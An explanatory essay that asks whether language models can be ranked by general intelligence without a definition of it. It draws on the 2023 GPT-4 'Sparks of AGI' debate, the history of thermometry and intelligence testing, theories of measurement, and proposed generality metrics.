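# Can "more general intelligence" be measured in language models without first defining general intelligence?

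## The claim about GPT-4 and what it would take to test it

General intelligence usually means competence across many kinds of mental task rather than skill at one. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. The phrase has a separate history in computer science. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, researchers took up "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) around the turn of the 21st century because they thought their field had become absorbed in single tasks such as chess. They never agreed on what the term meant.

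The lack of a definition began to matter when large language models arrived. A language model is a program that takes text and gives every possible next word a probability. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. If an unfinished sentence says that a professor gave a student a lower grade than he…, a trained model should rate "deserved" as a likely next word and "grapes" as a very unlikely one. By adding one word after another, such a model can produce an essay, a computer program or an exam answer, so people can try it on almost any task they can put into text.

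In March 2023, a Microsoft team led by Sébastien Bubeck published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about GPT-4, then the newest language model from Microsoft's partner OpenAI. The team argued that GPT-4 had a form of general intelligence, and more of it than earlier AI systems, while granting that the term has no agreed definition. The comparison is a claim about measurement because it ranks systems by how much of some property they have. People make similar claims about nearly every new model, so it would be useful to know whether anyone could check them.

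### What the Microsoft team did

Bubeck and his colleagues spent several months giving tasks to an early version of GPT-4 and recorded the results in 155 pages, made up largely of worked examples. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes several of them. Asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably, GPT-4 proposed setting out the eggs in three rows on the book and resting the laptop on top. It also wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and a letter in the voice of Mahatma Gandhi supporting an electron's run for US president.

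Bubeck put particular weight on a drawing task. The team asked for code that draws a unicorn, removed the horn, changed much of the remaining code and asked GPT-4 to turn the picture back into a unicorn. GPT-4 succeeded, which required finding the shapes that made up the head and working out where a horn belongs. Bubeck told Eisenstein in the 2023 feature *A test of artificial intelligence* that this was "undeniable evidence" of reasoning.

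Some of the tests had known right answers. The team tried variants of the Sally-Anne test, in which a child must work out where Sally will look for a toy that Anne moved while Sally was away. Wired's *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023) reported that the team also pointed to GPT-4's results on exams written for people, including the bar exam. The team judged the model's performance close to human level in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology. They also recorded that GPT-4 could not solve a Sudoku puzzle, made things up, and planned complex tasks poorly.

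A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a simple benchmark, a program reads "Paul tried to call George on the phone, but he wasn't available" and has to answer who was not available. Its score is the share of such questions it gets right, and anyone can give a second program the same questions and compare scores. Most of the worked examples were unlike this. The unicorn example produced a picture and a judgement about it, rather than a score.

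### Which models were on each side

According to the news site The Decoder, the paper's key message was that GPT-4 shows more general intelligence than older models, and the team rated it well above ChatGPT and Google's PaLM. Most of the direct comparisons were with GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Lyre (2024) recounts in *Understanding AI* that GPT-4 drew more inventively than GPT-3.5 and gave more far-sighted answers about what characters in invented scenes felt or intended.

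"Older models" could also mean the AI that came before GPT-4, ChatGPT and PaLM, with those three grouped as a new generation. Evidence for the claim under one reading does little to support it under the other. Showing that GPT-4 beats ChatGPT would not support the wider reading, which requires evidence that ChatGPT and PaLM beat their own predecessors.

The narrow comparison is easier to test, because it only requires giving GPT-4 and ChatGPT the same tasks under the same conditions. The wide comparison needs several models on each side and a rule for scoring tasks that the older systems cannot attempt. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, could not take a bar exam. Counting such tasks as failures guarantees that the new generation scores higher on breadth, but excluding them leaves almost nothing to compare.

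### "More", "general" and "intelligence"

The first word, "more", implies only a ranking. An ordinal scale is enough for that, since it gives the order of things without the size of the gaps between them, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal differences in number also stand for equal differences in the property. On a thermometer, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30.

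In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) combined the results of five benchmarks into one score for each of 19 models, with the weakest model at 0 and the strongest at 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 14, GPT-4 scored 58, and o1-preview, a later OpenAI model, scored 100. These scores rank GPT-4 above GPT-3.5 Turbo on those five benchmarks, and the 2023 claim requires only a ranking. But Krakauer also describes a model at 50 as halfway between the least and most capable in the sample. That holds only if a point represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale, and converting scores to a range of 0 to 100 does not ensure that.

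It may not even be possible to rank models by general intelligence. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, interviewed by Scientific American, pointed out that cognitive abilities can work against each other. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, and partly for the same reason they are poor long-term planners. If two models differ in that way, each does better on some tasks, and we can't say which has "more" general intelligence without deciding how much each task counts.

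"General" has two meanings that require different data. In the Microsoft paper it meant breadth, the range of things GPT-4 could do. Breadth can be studied in a single model, provided the tasks are a fair sample of some larger set rather than hand-picked. In psychometrics, the study of mental tests, the term describes correlations between abilities and not just their number, as Krakauer stresses. Those correlations can only be measured across many test-takers, so even ten times as many examples from GPT-4 alone would not have helped.

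"Intelligence" is the construct, the property testers want to measure, as distinct from the score they get. In the Winograd challenge, the construct is reasoning about everyday situations, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. Validity is how well the score supports a conclusion about the construct. Programs matched human scores on the Winograd challenge in less than a decade. Mitchell told Eisenstein that machines can reach correct answers without understanding, by using statistical associations in language that people would never notice. Where that happened, the percentage was accurate, but the conclusion that the program reasons was wrong.

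The same gap exists for the bar exam. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) classifies the Microsoft team's method as functionalist because the team judged GPT-4 by whether its outputs matched those expected of people on the same tests. A human candidate's pass is informative because examiners have long experience of what people who pass can later do. In 2023 nobody had such experience with GPT-4, and some of the questions might have been in its training data.

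### The objections, and a case for exploring

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, responded the day after the paper appeared. The team had described GPT-4 as an early, still incomplete version of an AGI system, which Marcus called silly in *The Sparks of AGI?* because it was "entirely open to interpretation". He asked whether a calculator, Siri, or Eliza, a chat program from the 1960s, might also count as an early and incomplete AGI. An experiment can't test a description if no result could count against it. Marcus also objected that OpenAI had disclosed neither the model's architecture nor its training data, so outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4 was handling new cases or familiar ones.

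Vagueness is a stronger objection to calling GPT-4 an "early version of AGI" than to saying it has "more general intelligence than" another system. Almost anything can be an early version of something undefined. The comparison is less flexible, and hardly anyone would hesitate to say that GPT-4 has more general intelligence than a calculator. Similar systems are harder to compare. A sceptic can accept every side-by-side result between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 but attribute GPT-4's advantage to wider knowledge or a better prose style, and an informal collection of examples provides no rule for distinguishing those from greater intelligence. The complaint about secrecy applies fully to both claims.

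Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, raised an objection about validity, accepting the examples but rejecting the team's conclusions from them. In Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023), Ringer said that the paper "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims". Ringer also said that praising a system's high intelligence encourages users to trust it even when it is deeply flawed. That is a good reason to choose words carefully, but it has no bearing on whether GPT-4 outdid its predecessors.

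Other researchers could not rerun the work. Mitchell noted that it was unclear which version of GPT-4 the team had used or how OpenAI had trained it. OpenAI had not yet fine-tuned that version to avoid hate speech and other unwanted output, and Microsoft said that the public version was less powerful, according to Khaleej Times. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University accused Microsoft of using the format of a research paper for publicity, and observed that the team called its approach subjective and informal in the introduction.

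There is still a decent case for the team's approach. A fixed benchmark covers only what its designers thought to ask, and in early 2023 few people had much idea what to ask of GPT-4. The best-validated tests of human cognition are also thoroughly documented in published work that is probably in a model's training data, and unusual requests offer some protection against memorised answers. Lyre argues that many of the team's tests, such as the rhyming proof, combined domains in ways almost certainly missing from the training data. Samuel Bowman, an AI researcher at New York University, similarly recommended to Eisenstein that tests be made up to look like nothing on the internet. The team also altered the code in the unicorn task, which was a useful second step because a memorised unicorn drawing would have been little help with the altered version.

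This kind of exploration cannot provide a success rate over a defined set of tasks. The researchers chose their tasks as they went, while looking at one model's answers, and striking answers are more likely to be published than dull ones. Testing broadly was still reasonable. Eisenstein describes it as one route to better evaluation, if researchers make it more systematic and reproducible than the Microsoft study was. His example is BIG-Bench, a set of around 200 tests that a Google-led collaboration assembled in 2022. The 155-page study is best treated as a source of hypotheses. Testing them would require giving both models new tasks that were fixed in advance.

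### How things stand in 2026

GPT-4 kept its lead for about a year. Willison (2024), in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, counted four models from four companies that had come near it or passed it within four weeks, and newer models have long since surpassed it. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set October 23, 2026 as the date developers would lose access to versions of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Outsiders never had the early version that Microsoft tested, and now they have lost the obvious substitutes on both sides of the comparison. A study of the 2023 claim will mostly have to rely on scores that people recorded while the models were available.

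The wider argument resumed in February 2026, when *Nature* published an essay by four scholars at the University of California San Diego. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) answers yes. According to Johnson's summary for the university, the essay argues that general intelligence consists of breadth (abilities in several domains) and depth (strong performance within them), and that evidence for it comes in three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next includes gold-medal olympiad results and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest consists of revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They hold that leading models have reached the first two tiers and that few humans reach the third.

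They do not offer a cut-off. In passages that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes, they concede that any exact threshold is arbitrary but argue that people can recognise clear cases without one, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it. This partly answers Marcus's question about the calculator, but it doesn't help to judge which of two closely matched language models has more general intelligence.

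*Nature* then published replies. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus released a preprint titled *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*. In the longer version of their reply, which Marcus posted as *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that benchmark success is weak evidence because developers can train for it. They add that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues reached their conclusion by weakening the term. Their list of what current systems get wrong will soon be out of date. The most useful part for measurement is an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The two often gave the same verdicts, but people held back from judging when they had little evidence, whereas the models tended to answer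 confidently. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus take this as a sign that matching behaviour can hide different processes. But the difference did appear in behaviour, in how confident the answers were, so the experiment also supports building better tests.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to treating people and models as two comparable black boxes. Engineers built language models and know their operating principle, the prediction of text, and Vannacci regards that principle as a sufficient explanation of what the models do. On this view, establishing general intelligence would require behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain. This condition cannot guide a test, because an engineered system's mechanism produces everything it does, so no such system could meet it. Unless people are exempt, the condition would also make human intelligence depend on neuroscience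 staying incomplete.

Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, found a problem for comparing models. Chen and colleagues begin from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, which makes human abilities the standard for which tasks count. But when they answer the objection that language models have no bodies, they dismiss the demand for physical skills as a bias in favour of humans, and so exclude some of the tasks that standard would include. One research team could follow the first approach and another the second, and their tests could rank the same two models in opposite orders.

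## Whether measurement can begin before a definition

Suppose two research teams rank the same two models in opposite orders. Nobody can check either ranking against the amount of general intelligence each model really has, because that amount cannot be observed and the teams built their tests to find it. Anyone who tries to measure something hidden faces this circularity. Physicists overcame it for temperature, although they had no satisfactory definition of temperature for about 250 years after the first thermometers. Psychologists started measuring human intelligence in a similar way and got less far. The difference between the two histories suggests what a study of language models needs at the start if it has no definition.

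### The circle

Suppose someone wants to measure a quantity X, such as temperature, but can only observe another quantity Y, such as the height of mercury in a tube. They need a rule, X = f(Y), to convert Y into X. To test the rule, they would have to check it against paired values of X and Y, but they need the rule to get the values of X. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "to do with laws"). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of course slides on Chang's book of the same name, presents the problem in these steps.

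*The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology*, by David Kellen and colleagues, says that psychologists face the same difficulty, usually without admitting it. The paper calls this the problem of coordination and argues that data alone can't determine how a theoretical concept relates to what psychologists observe. For example, if a person's test score rises from 40% to 60%, we can't tell from the scores alone whether the underlying ability grew a lot or a little.

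The 2023 claim about GPT-4 needs only a ranking, so the exact form of the rule doesn't matter as long as more of X always goes with more of Y. Even this condition can fail. For example, water shrinks slightly as it warms from 0 to about 4°C, so the level in a water thermometer falls while the temperature rises. Someone who had only water thermometers would rank some cold days in the wrong order and couldn't discover the mistake.

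### How temperature became measurable

People could tell hot things from cold ones long before they had thermometers, and they agreed in clear cases. Touch is less reliable for close comparisons. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both into the same bowl of lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second.

The thermoscope improved on touch. It contained a fluid that expanded when warmed, so its level rose and fell with temperature, but the level had no meaningful number attached, so the scale was only ordinal. People trusted it mainly because it usually agreed with touch. Yet when it showed the same level throughout the lukewarm bowl, they concluded that their hands had misled them. Chang's explanation, which NYU quotes, is a "principle of respect", under which a new standard must agree with the old one well enough to count as a standard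 for the same thing, but can correct it in particular cases.

Instrument makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, to put numbers on temperature. The astronomer Edmond Halley complained in 1693 that each maker kept standards unconnected to anyone else's. Early proposals for fixed points included the first night frost, melting butter, deep caves, and the hottest water in which a person could bear to hold a hand still. A thermoscope was enough to test these proposals, because makers only had to check whether its fluid returned to the same mark each time the event happened.

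Even the temperature of boiling water proved unsteady. It depends on air pressure, so a Royal Society committee formed in 1776 recommended a standard pressure. Jean-André De Luc, who worked on thermometers in the same period, found that water warms by more than a degree between the first bubbles and a full boil. He also spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air, after which it did not boil until 112.2°C. In 1812 the chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and 100°C in a metal one. The steam above the water was steadier and became the new fixed point, but around 1880 John Aitken showed that steam can cool below its usual temperature without condensing if the air has no dust in it. The fixed points had worked because ordinary water contains air and ordinary air contains dust, though nobody knew that this was why when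 they adopted them.

Makers could set thermometers with different liquids to agree at the two fixed points, 0 and 100, but the readings still differed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26. De Luc tried to find the right liquid by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which ought to give exactly 50. Mercury came closest of the seven liquids in one of De Luc's comparisons. But the method assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by each degree. Rival theories of heat disagreed about that, and settling the dispute would have taken a thermometer that everyone already trusted. John Dalton's theory implied that the mixtures were warmer than De Luc had calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler.

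In 1847 the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault published results from a test that needed no theory of heat. He reasoned that if instruments of one type measure temperature correctly, they must at least agree in the same conditions. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities never differed by more than 0.3 degrees in readings up to about 340°C, so Regnault chose air for high temperatures.

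The test assumes what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property can't have two different values in the same situation. The test can rule out instruments without proving that the remaining one is right. If air expanded unevenly as it warmed, all air thermometers would be wrong in the same way and would still agree. NYU notes that Regnault never established that air expands evenly. And if two types of thermometer had each passed the test while disagreeing with each other, the test could not have decided between them. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* adds that there were always more conditions to vary, so physicists eventually had to judge that the agreement was good enough.

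Instruments of different kinds are less likely to share a fault, so their agreement is better evidence. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank inside them. Critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool, and found that Wedgwood's temperatures were too high. In Chang's view, each of these other methods was as poorly founded as Wedgwood's. Their main advantage was that they agreed with one another.

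Theory came last, in 1848, when William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a definition of temperature based on the work an ideal heat engine could do, without reference to mercury, air or any other substance. Nobody could build an ideal engine, so physicists kept their gas thermometers and used the new theory to work out how far the readings were off. Calculating the corrections required readings from the same imperfect thermometers, so physicists repeated the calculation using the corrected readings.

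Chang calls this way of working epistemic iteration. Researchers use a standard they know to be imperfect to build a better one, then use the better one to find faults in the first. A small example from NYU is measuring the temperature of a mixture of two fluids that start at different temperatures. The vessel's own temperature affects the result, so the vessel should start at the temperature of the mixture, which is what the experimenter wants to find out. The experimenter therefore starts the vessel halfway between the two fluids' temperatures, measures the mixture, sets the vessel to that reading and repeats until the error is small enough.

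The slides compare the process to Newton's method, which solves equations by improving a guess in steps. The method can fail if the first guess is poor. Likewise, although the history of temperature shows that measurement can begin before a definition, a particular attempt may never reach one.

### Intelligence tests from Binet to Boring

Psychologists have looked to the history of thermometry for guidance. Bringmann and Eronen (2016), for example, use temperature in *Heating up the measurement debate* to draw parallels between measurement in psychology and in physics. Early intelligence tests resemble early thermometry in one respect, since the makers of both started with practical judgements and no theory.

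Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, traces the field to Paris, where the psychologist Alfred Binet and his collaborator Théodore Simon produced a set of tests in 1905 to identify schoolchildren who needed special classes. They described intelligence as a faculty of judgement but did not explain how it worked, because earlier theories had been too speculative to use for measurement. They relied instead on two outside checks. The tests for each age had to suit the average child of that age, and the results had to fit other evidence about the children, such as their teachers' assessments. When the results did not fit, Binet and Simon changed the tests and tried again.

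Charles Spearman's 1904 study found correlations between children's judgements of pitch, brightness and weight, and Spearman inferred a general intelligence behind all three. This procedure seems to avoid the need for a definition, since the data are supposed to reveal the property. It also could have failed, because the abilities might have turned out to be unrelated. But correlations don't establish what produces them, and the choice of tests affects which correlations appear.

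By 1923 there were many intelligence tests but still no agreed definition of intelligence. The American psychologist Edwin Boring proposed limiting the word to what the tests test. Akbay reads this as a serious attempt to keep the concept within what the tests could measure, though it can sound like a joke at the profession's expense. Boring used the proposal to answer the complaint that timed tests are unfair to people who work slowly but carefully. He compared such people to less powerful cars that have to climb a hill in low gear. If they travel more smoothly, they have some other ability, which isn't intelligence as the tests test it.

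Boring's proposal that intelligence is whatever a test measures ends the argument about definitions, but it also means the test can't be wrong about intelligence. A physicist in 1847 who defined temperature as whatever a mercury thermometer measures would have had no reason to worry when two of them differed by 6.5 degrees.

### The charge of degenerate bootstrapping

Akbay accepts that a young science has to bootstrap, adjusting its definitions, measurements and explanations to one another, but objects that intelligence testing never stopped doing so. Over a century, the tests became more reliable and better standardised, but psychologists learned little about what they were measuring. Akbay calls this "degenerate bootstrapping" and contrasts it with thermometry, where better instruments led to better theories, which in turn led to better instruments.

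Lewis Terman of Stanford adapted Binet's scale in 1916, dropping questions that were too hard or too easy. The scores formed a roughly bell-shaped curve, which Terman at first took as a discovery about intelligence. By 1937 Terman and Maud Merrill recognised that they had to assume the curve to get a scale with equal units, and compared this to "lifting oneself over the fence by one's bootstraps". They judged the revised test's validity by how well it agreed with the old version. David Wechsler, whose tests later became the most widely used, criticised this kind of validation, and also asked how teachers' opinions could validate a test that Binet had designed to improve on them. But Wechsler went on to rely on the same sort of evidence.

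The shape of the curve and the equality of the units matter less for a ranking, because they affect how far apart two people are, and the order can stay the same whichever curve and units are chosen. Terman and Merrill made a more serious decision when they removed items that seemed relatively unfair to one sex, which helped to even out a small average difference between girls and boys. Those items may have been unfair, but they had decided roughly what the comparison should show before they made it, so the scores could not be evidence about whether girls and boys differed on average. A team that dropped every benchmark on which a new model did unexpectedly badly would have the same problem.

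Akbay's central objection is that the outside checks on intelligence tests were never really independent of the tests. School exams resemble intelligence tests, so it is unsurprising that their results match, and high-status jobs usually require qualifications that depend on exams. Newer tests have more kinds of supporting evidence, but much of it comes from correlations with other tests that share the same assumptions. The evidence for a property is stronger when several independent methods can detect it, and Akbay thinks intelligence research mostly lacks such methods.

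Brain research might have provided an independent check on intelligence tests. The Parieto-Frontal Integration Theory, which Rex Jung and Richard Haier published in 2007, attributes differences in intelligence to a network of areas towards the front and back of the brain. One early imaging study found that people with higher test scores used less energy in the brain while solving puzzles, which suggested that intelligent brains are more efficient. Later results were mixed. In one study, men who were better at mathematics had more brain activity during mathematics questions, but women showed no significant relationship. Akbay objects that researchers decided which brain measurements were relevant to intelligence by checking whether they correlated with IQ, so the measurements could not independently check the tests. Akbay still thinks such work could avoid this circularity if it explained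 how people learn and solve problems, whether or not the findings matched IQ.

The contrast with thermometry gives the physicists slightly too much credit. Checking a thermoscope against touch is no less circular than checking a test against teachers' judgments, and for two centuries thermometer makers had no good theory either. But they found that readings differed with the liquid, the type of glass and the kind of vessel, and they treated these disagreements as facts to explain. Akbay's case is strongest where the test makers instead removed such disagreements by redesigning the test.

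### The reply from prediction

The best defence of intelligence tests is that they predict things. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein argued in 1973 that a young science is often justified by "pragmatic predictiveness" over a limited range of events, without a deep theory. Engineers used thermometers successfully before Kelvin. If a score helps to predict how someone will do years later in a setting the test makers never saw, it must carry some information about that person. Many psychologists go further and say that a real trait of general intelligence best explains the predictions.

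Akbay replies that the most impressive predictions are of school results, which are too similar to the tests to count for much. For job performance, Akbay cites a correlation of about 0.2, which means that differences in scores account for about 4% of the variation in performance. That is weak, but it is some evidence against the view that the tests are entirely circular, because nobody built job performance into them. The figure may also understate the relationship, since employers have already turned away many low-scoring applicants and supervisors' ratings are imprecise.

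Prediction therefore shows that scores reflect something beyond the test, but not that this something is intelligence. Schooling, motivation and familiarity with written tests could each help a person do well both on a test and later at work. The same problem arises with language models. If a benchmark accurately predicts how useful programmers will find a model, a model with a high score may be more intelligent than its rivals, or its developer may have trained it on more code. A buyer doesn't need to know which explanation is right, but someone who claims that the model has more general intelligence does.

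### Whether a test needs a real property behind it

Boring's remark belongs to a family of views called operationalism. Its best-known advocate was Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. All existing gauges broke down at those pressures, so he had to invent new ones and ask what they measured. In 1927 he wrote that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". Measuring a room with a ruler and measuring the distance to the moon with light are different operations, so strictly, on this view, they involve two concepts of length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains that Bridgman still allowed one name for both if they gave the same results wherever both could be used.

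Under operationalism, every battery of benchmarks for language models would define its own kind of intelligence. If two batteries ranked GPT-4 and a rival in opposite orders, they would be measuring two different concepts with the same name, so the results would not contradict each other. Operationalism is useful because it requires researchers to say exactly what they did, but few philosophers accept it as a full account of meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives several reasons, including that scientists try to reduce measurement error, which makes little sense if the measurement itself defines the correct answer.

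Realists hold that a measurement is an attempt to estimate something that exists whether or not anyone measures it. In a well-known version from 2004, the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and two co-authors defined a test as a valid measure of an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A mercury thermometer qualifies because a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand. This view easily accommodates error, and it also explains why different methods often agree, since they respond to the same thing.

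Even under realism, researchers can start trying to measure general intelligence without knowing whether it exists. Larroulet Philippi (2020), in *Valid for What?*, separates whether a test is valid from whether anyone has good grounds for thinking so. Researchers can suppose that an attribute exists, work out what a test of it should show, and drop the supposition if the results go against it.

Larroulet Philippi objects instead that the 2004 definition doesn't specify how strong the causal link must be. If every difference in intelligence had to change the score and nothing else could, no intelligence test would pass. A test has a limited number of questions, so it misses small differences, and mood, motivation and concentration also affect the score. If only some differences in intelligence had to cause some differences in the score, too many tests would pass. For example, suppose that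 intelligence affects education, education affects income, and income affects the size of people's houses. Measuring people's houses would then be a valid intelligence test. Larroulet Philippi concludes that the right strength depends on what the researchers want to find out.

On this purpose-relative view, a benchmark can be valid for choosing a coding assistant but invalid for comparing general intelligence. That seems right, and it means a benchmark's validity should be judged for a stated purpose. But it doesn't make the 2023 claim easier to test. The purpose there is to find out which model has more of a certain property, so it matters a great deal whether that property exists.

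Regnault's approach is a workable compromise. He assumed that temperature has one value in each situation when he compared air thermometers, and conflicting readings would have revealed a problem. Researchers who compare language models could likewise assume that a single ordering by general intelligence exists and look for results that don't fit it, without first deciding whether it does.

### What language models have to start with

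Thermometry began with clear cases that everyone accepted, and language models have some too. GPT-4 is more generally intelligent than a pocket calculator, and the leading models of 2026 are more generally intelligent than GPT-3.5. A test that reversed either judgement would probably be a bad test. But impressions are a poor guide to closer pairs, much as touch is a poor guide to the temperature of lukewarm water. A fluent answer can seem more intelligent than a clumsy one with the same content, and the impression also depends on which model the person used last.

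An ordering is harder to establish. It requires, among other things, that if model A is at least as capable as B, and B at least as capable as C, then A is at least as capable as C. Percentages on one benchmark meet this condition automatically because they are numbers, but several benchmarks may rank the same models differently. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, observes that AI researchers want to measure many partly overlapping attributes, and that the theoretical basis for combining or even ordering them can be weak. Unlike two cups of water, which can always be ordered by temperature, two models with different strengths might have no overall order, and a study should be able to report that as a result.

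There are many benchmarks for language models, but few are clearly independent of one another. They often use similar kinds of question, and developers may train their models with the same benchmarks in mind. If ten such tests agree, the agreement could come from a shared fault, as it would have among air thermometers if air expanded unevenly. It would be more convincing if models ranked in the same order on written questions, on long practical jobs with checkable results, and on unfamiliar games invented after the models' training had ended. These tests have different weaknesses, as did the methods that Wedgwood's critics used.

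Perrier also complains that AI evaluation has very little metrology, the science of keeping measurements comparable across places and times. Language models are well suited to it in one way, because anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, can run the same model years later under the same settings. Such a model could serve as a fixed reference for checking whether a new test, or a new version of an old one, gives stable results. A model available only through a company's servers is a worse choice because the company can change or withdraw it, as OpenAI has done with GPT-4.

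The last requirement is that researchers be willing to revise the concept. Physicists switched from boiling water to steam when calibrating thermometers, and later stopped defining temperature by any substance. Studies of language models might show that general intelligence is two properties, perhaps breadth of knowledge and skill with unfamiliar problems, and that models rank differently on each. Researchers would then have to compare models on each property separately instead of asking which has more general intelligence.

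Revision is also easy to abuse. People can loosen a concept to get the result they want, as critics accused Chen and colleagues of doing, or tighten it to escape a result they dislike. A change is more credible if researchers make it because independent tests conflict than because of which model won. They can make their reasons easier to judge by writing down, before testing any model, what sort of conflict would make them abandon a single ranking.

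## Deciding what "more general intelligence" is to mean

Researchers can compare two language models without a finished theory of general intelligence, but they have to decide what result would show that one model has more of it. "More general intelligence" could mean at least four things: that a model succeeds more often on average, that it succeeds at more kinds of task, that it makes fewer mistakes on tasks easier than the hardest ones it can do, or that it learns new tasks faster. Often one model is ahead on all four, and the choice hardly matters. But different meanings can also lead to different rankings, even from a single set of scores.

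### One set of scores, two winners

Suppose we test two models, A and B, on five task families. A task family is a group of tasks that draw on much the same skill, such as coding or legal reasoning. Researchers count each family as one unit when they judge breadth. Each family has 100 questions, numbered from easiest to hardest. A correctly answers the easiest 95 questions in three families but only the easiest 20 in the other two. B correctly answers the easiest 60 in all five.

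A has the higher average, 65% against 60%. B is broader, since it answers at least half the questions in all five families, while A does so in only three. B is also more consistent, because it never misses a question easier than the hardest one it can answer. A can answer question 95 in its strong families, but it misses 150 questions at that level or below in its weak ones. The scores don't show which model learns faster, because they measure only what the models can already do.

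Real test-takers can differ in the same way. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on letter series, in which the test-taker works out the next letter or a missing one. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less consistent than most of the people. They solved some hard series that followed such progressions but failed simple series with other patterns.

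People who argue about GPT-4 have interpreted "more general intelligence" differently. The Microsoft team took "general" to mean breadth, while GPT-4's exam results are mainly evidence about average success. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, which is closer to the interpretation based on learning.

### Measuring generality instead of intelligence

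Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring generality directly instead of intelligence. They find three assumptions behind tests of machine intelligence: generality, that an AI system should do well across many tasks; stability, that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence; and realism, that intelligence is a real property that produces a system's successes. They keep only generality, since one can find out how many tasks a model can do without knowing what intelligence is.

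They illustrate the point with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for all three sports and gets a versatile player. The second assumes that handball and badminton are enough, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and finds that no such quantity can serve all three sports. The example is less convincing than it looks, because its outcomes are stipulated. The versatile robot can play polo because its engineer trained it for polo.

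The same difficulty affects their formal definition, which makes generality a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks:

E(M) = the average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(M, t) is model M's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of drawing each task. Once someone has chosen Q, the definition is exact and doesn't mention intelligence. But choosing Q means deciding how much each task counts, which is much of what defining general intelligence would involve. If the five families in the earlier example are equally likely, A beats B by 65 to 60. If A's two weak families make up half of Q, A's expected score falls to 57.5 and B wins.

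Dhar and colleagues also argue that intelligence benchmarks are a poor guide to usefulness. Models that do better on ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, are not always the ones people prefer on LMArena, where users vote on models' answers. This is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its puzzle scores, but it is weaker evidence against measuring intelligence, because voters may be rewarding a pleasant style.

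Their mathematical argument is right to favor testing many tasks, but it is too optimistic about how much extra questions help. They conclude that the error in estimating a model's overall performance shrinks as the total number of questions across all tasks grows. But an earlier step in their proof contains an error term that depends only on the number of tasks, so a researcher who asks 1,000 questions on one task still learns little about the model's performance on the others.

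### A formula that marks down the better model

An average also conceals how a model fails. Of two models with the same average, one may fail only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. Dhar and colleagues therefore give each task a difficulty, h, and draw a curve, ψ(h), that shows the model's average success at each difficulty. They then calculate how spread out the successes are:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

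In this formula, h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the model solves, and generality is 1/S, where S is the spread. A small spread is intended to mean that the model reliably solves tasks up to some level of difficulty and fails the harder ones.

The formula, however, can give a lower generality to a model that solves more tasks. Suppose a model solves every task up to difficulty H and nothing beyond. Then ψ(h) is 1 between 0 and H, the average h̄ is H/2, and S² is H³/12. With H = 3, S² is 2.25, S is 1.5 and generality is 0.67. With H = 9, S² is 60.75, S is about 7.8 and generality is 0.13. The second model's generality is about a fifth of the first's, even though it solves everything the first does and a great deal more.

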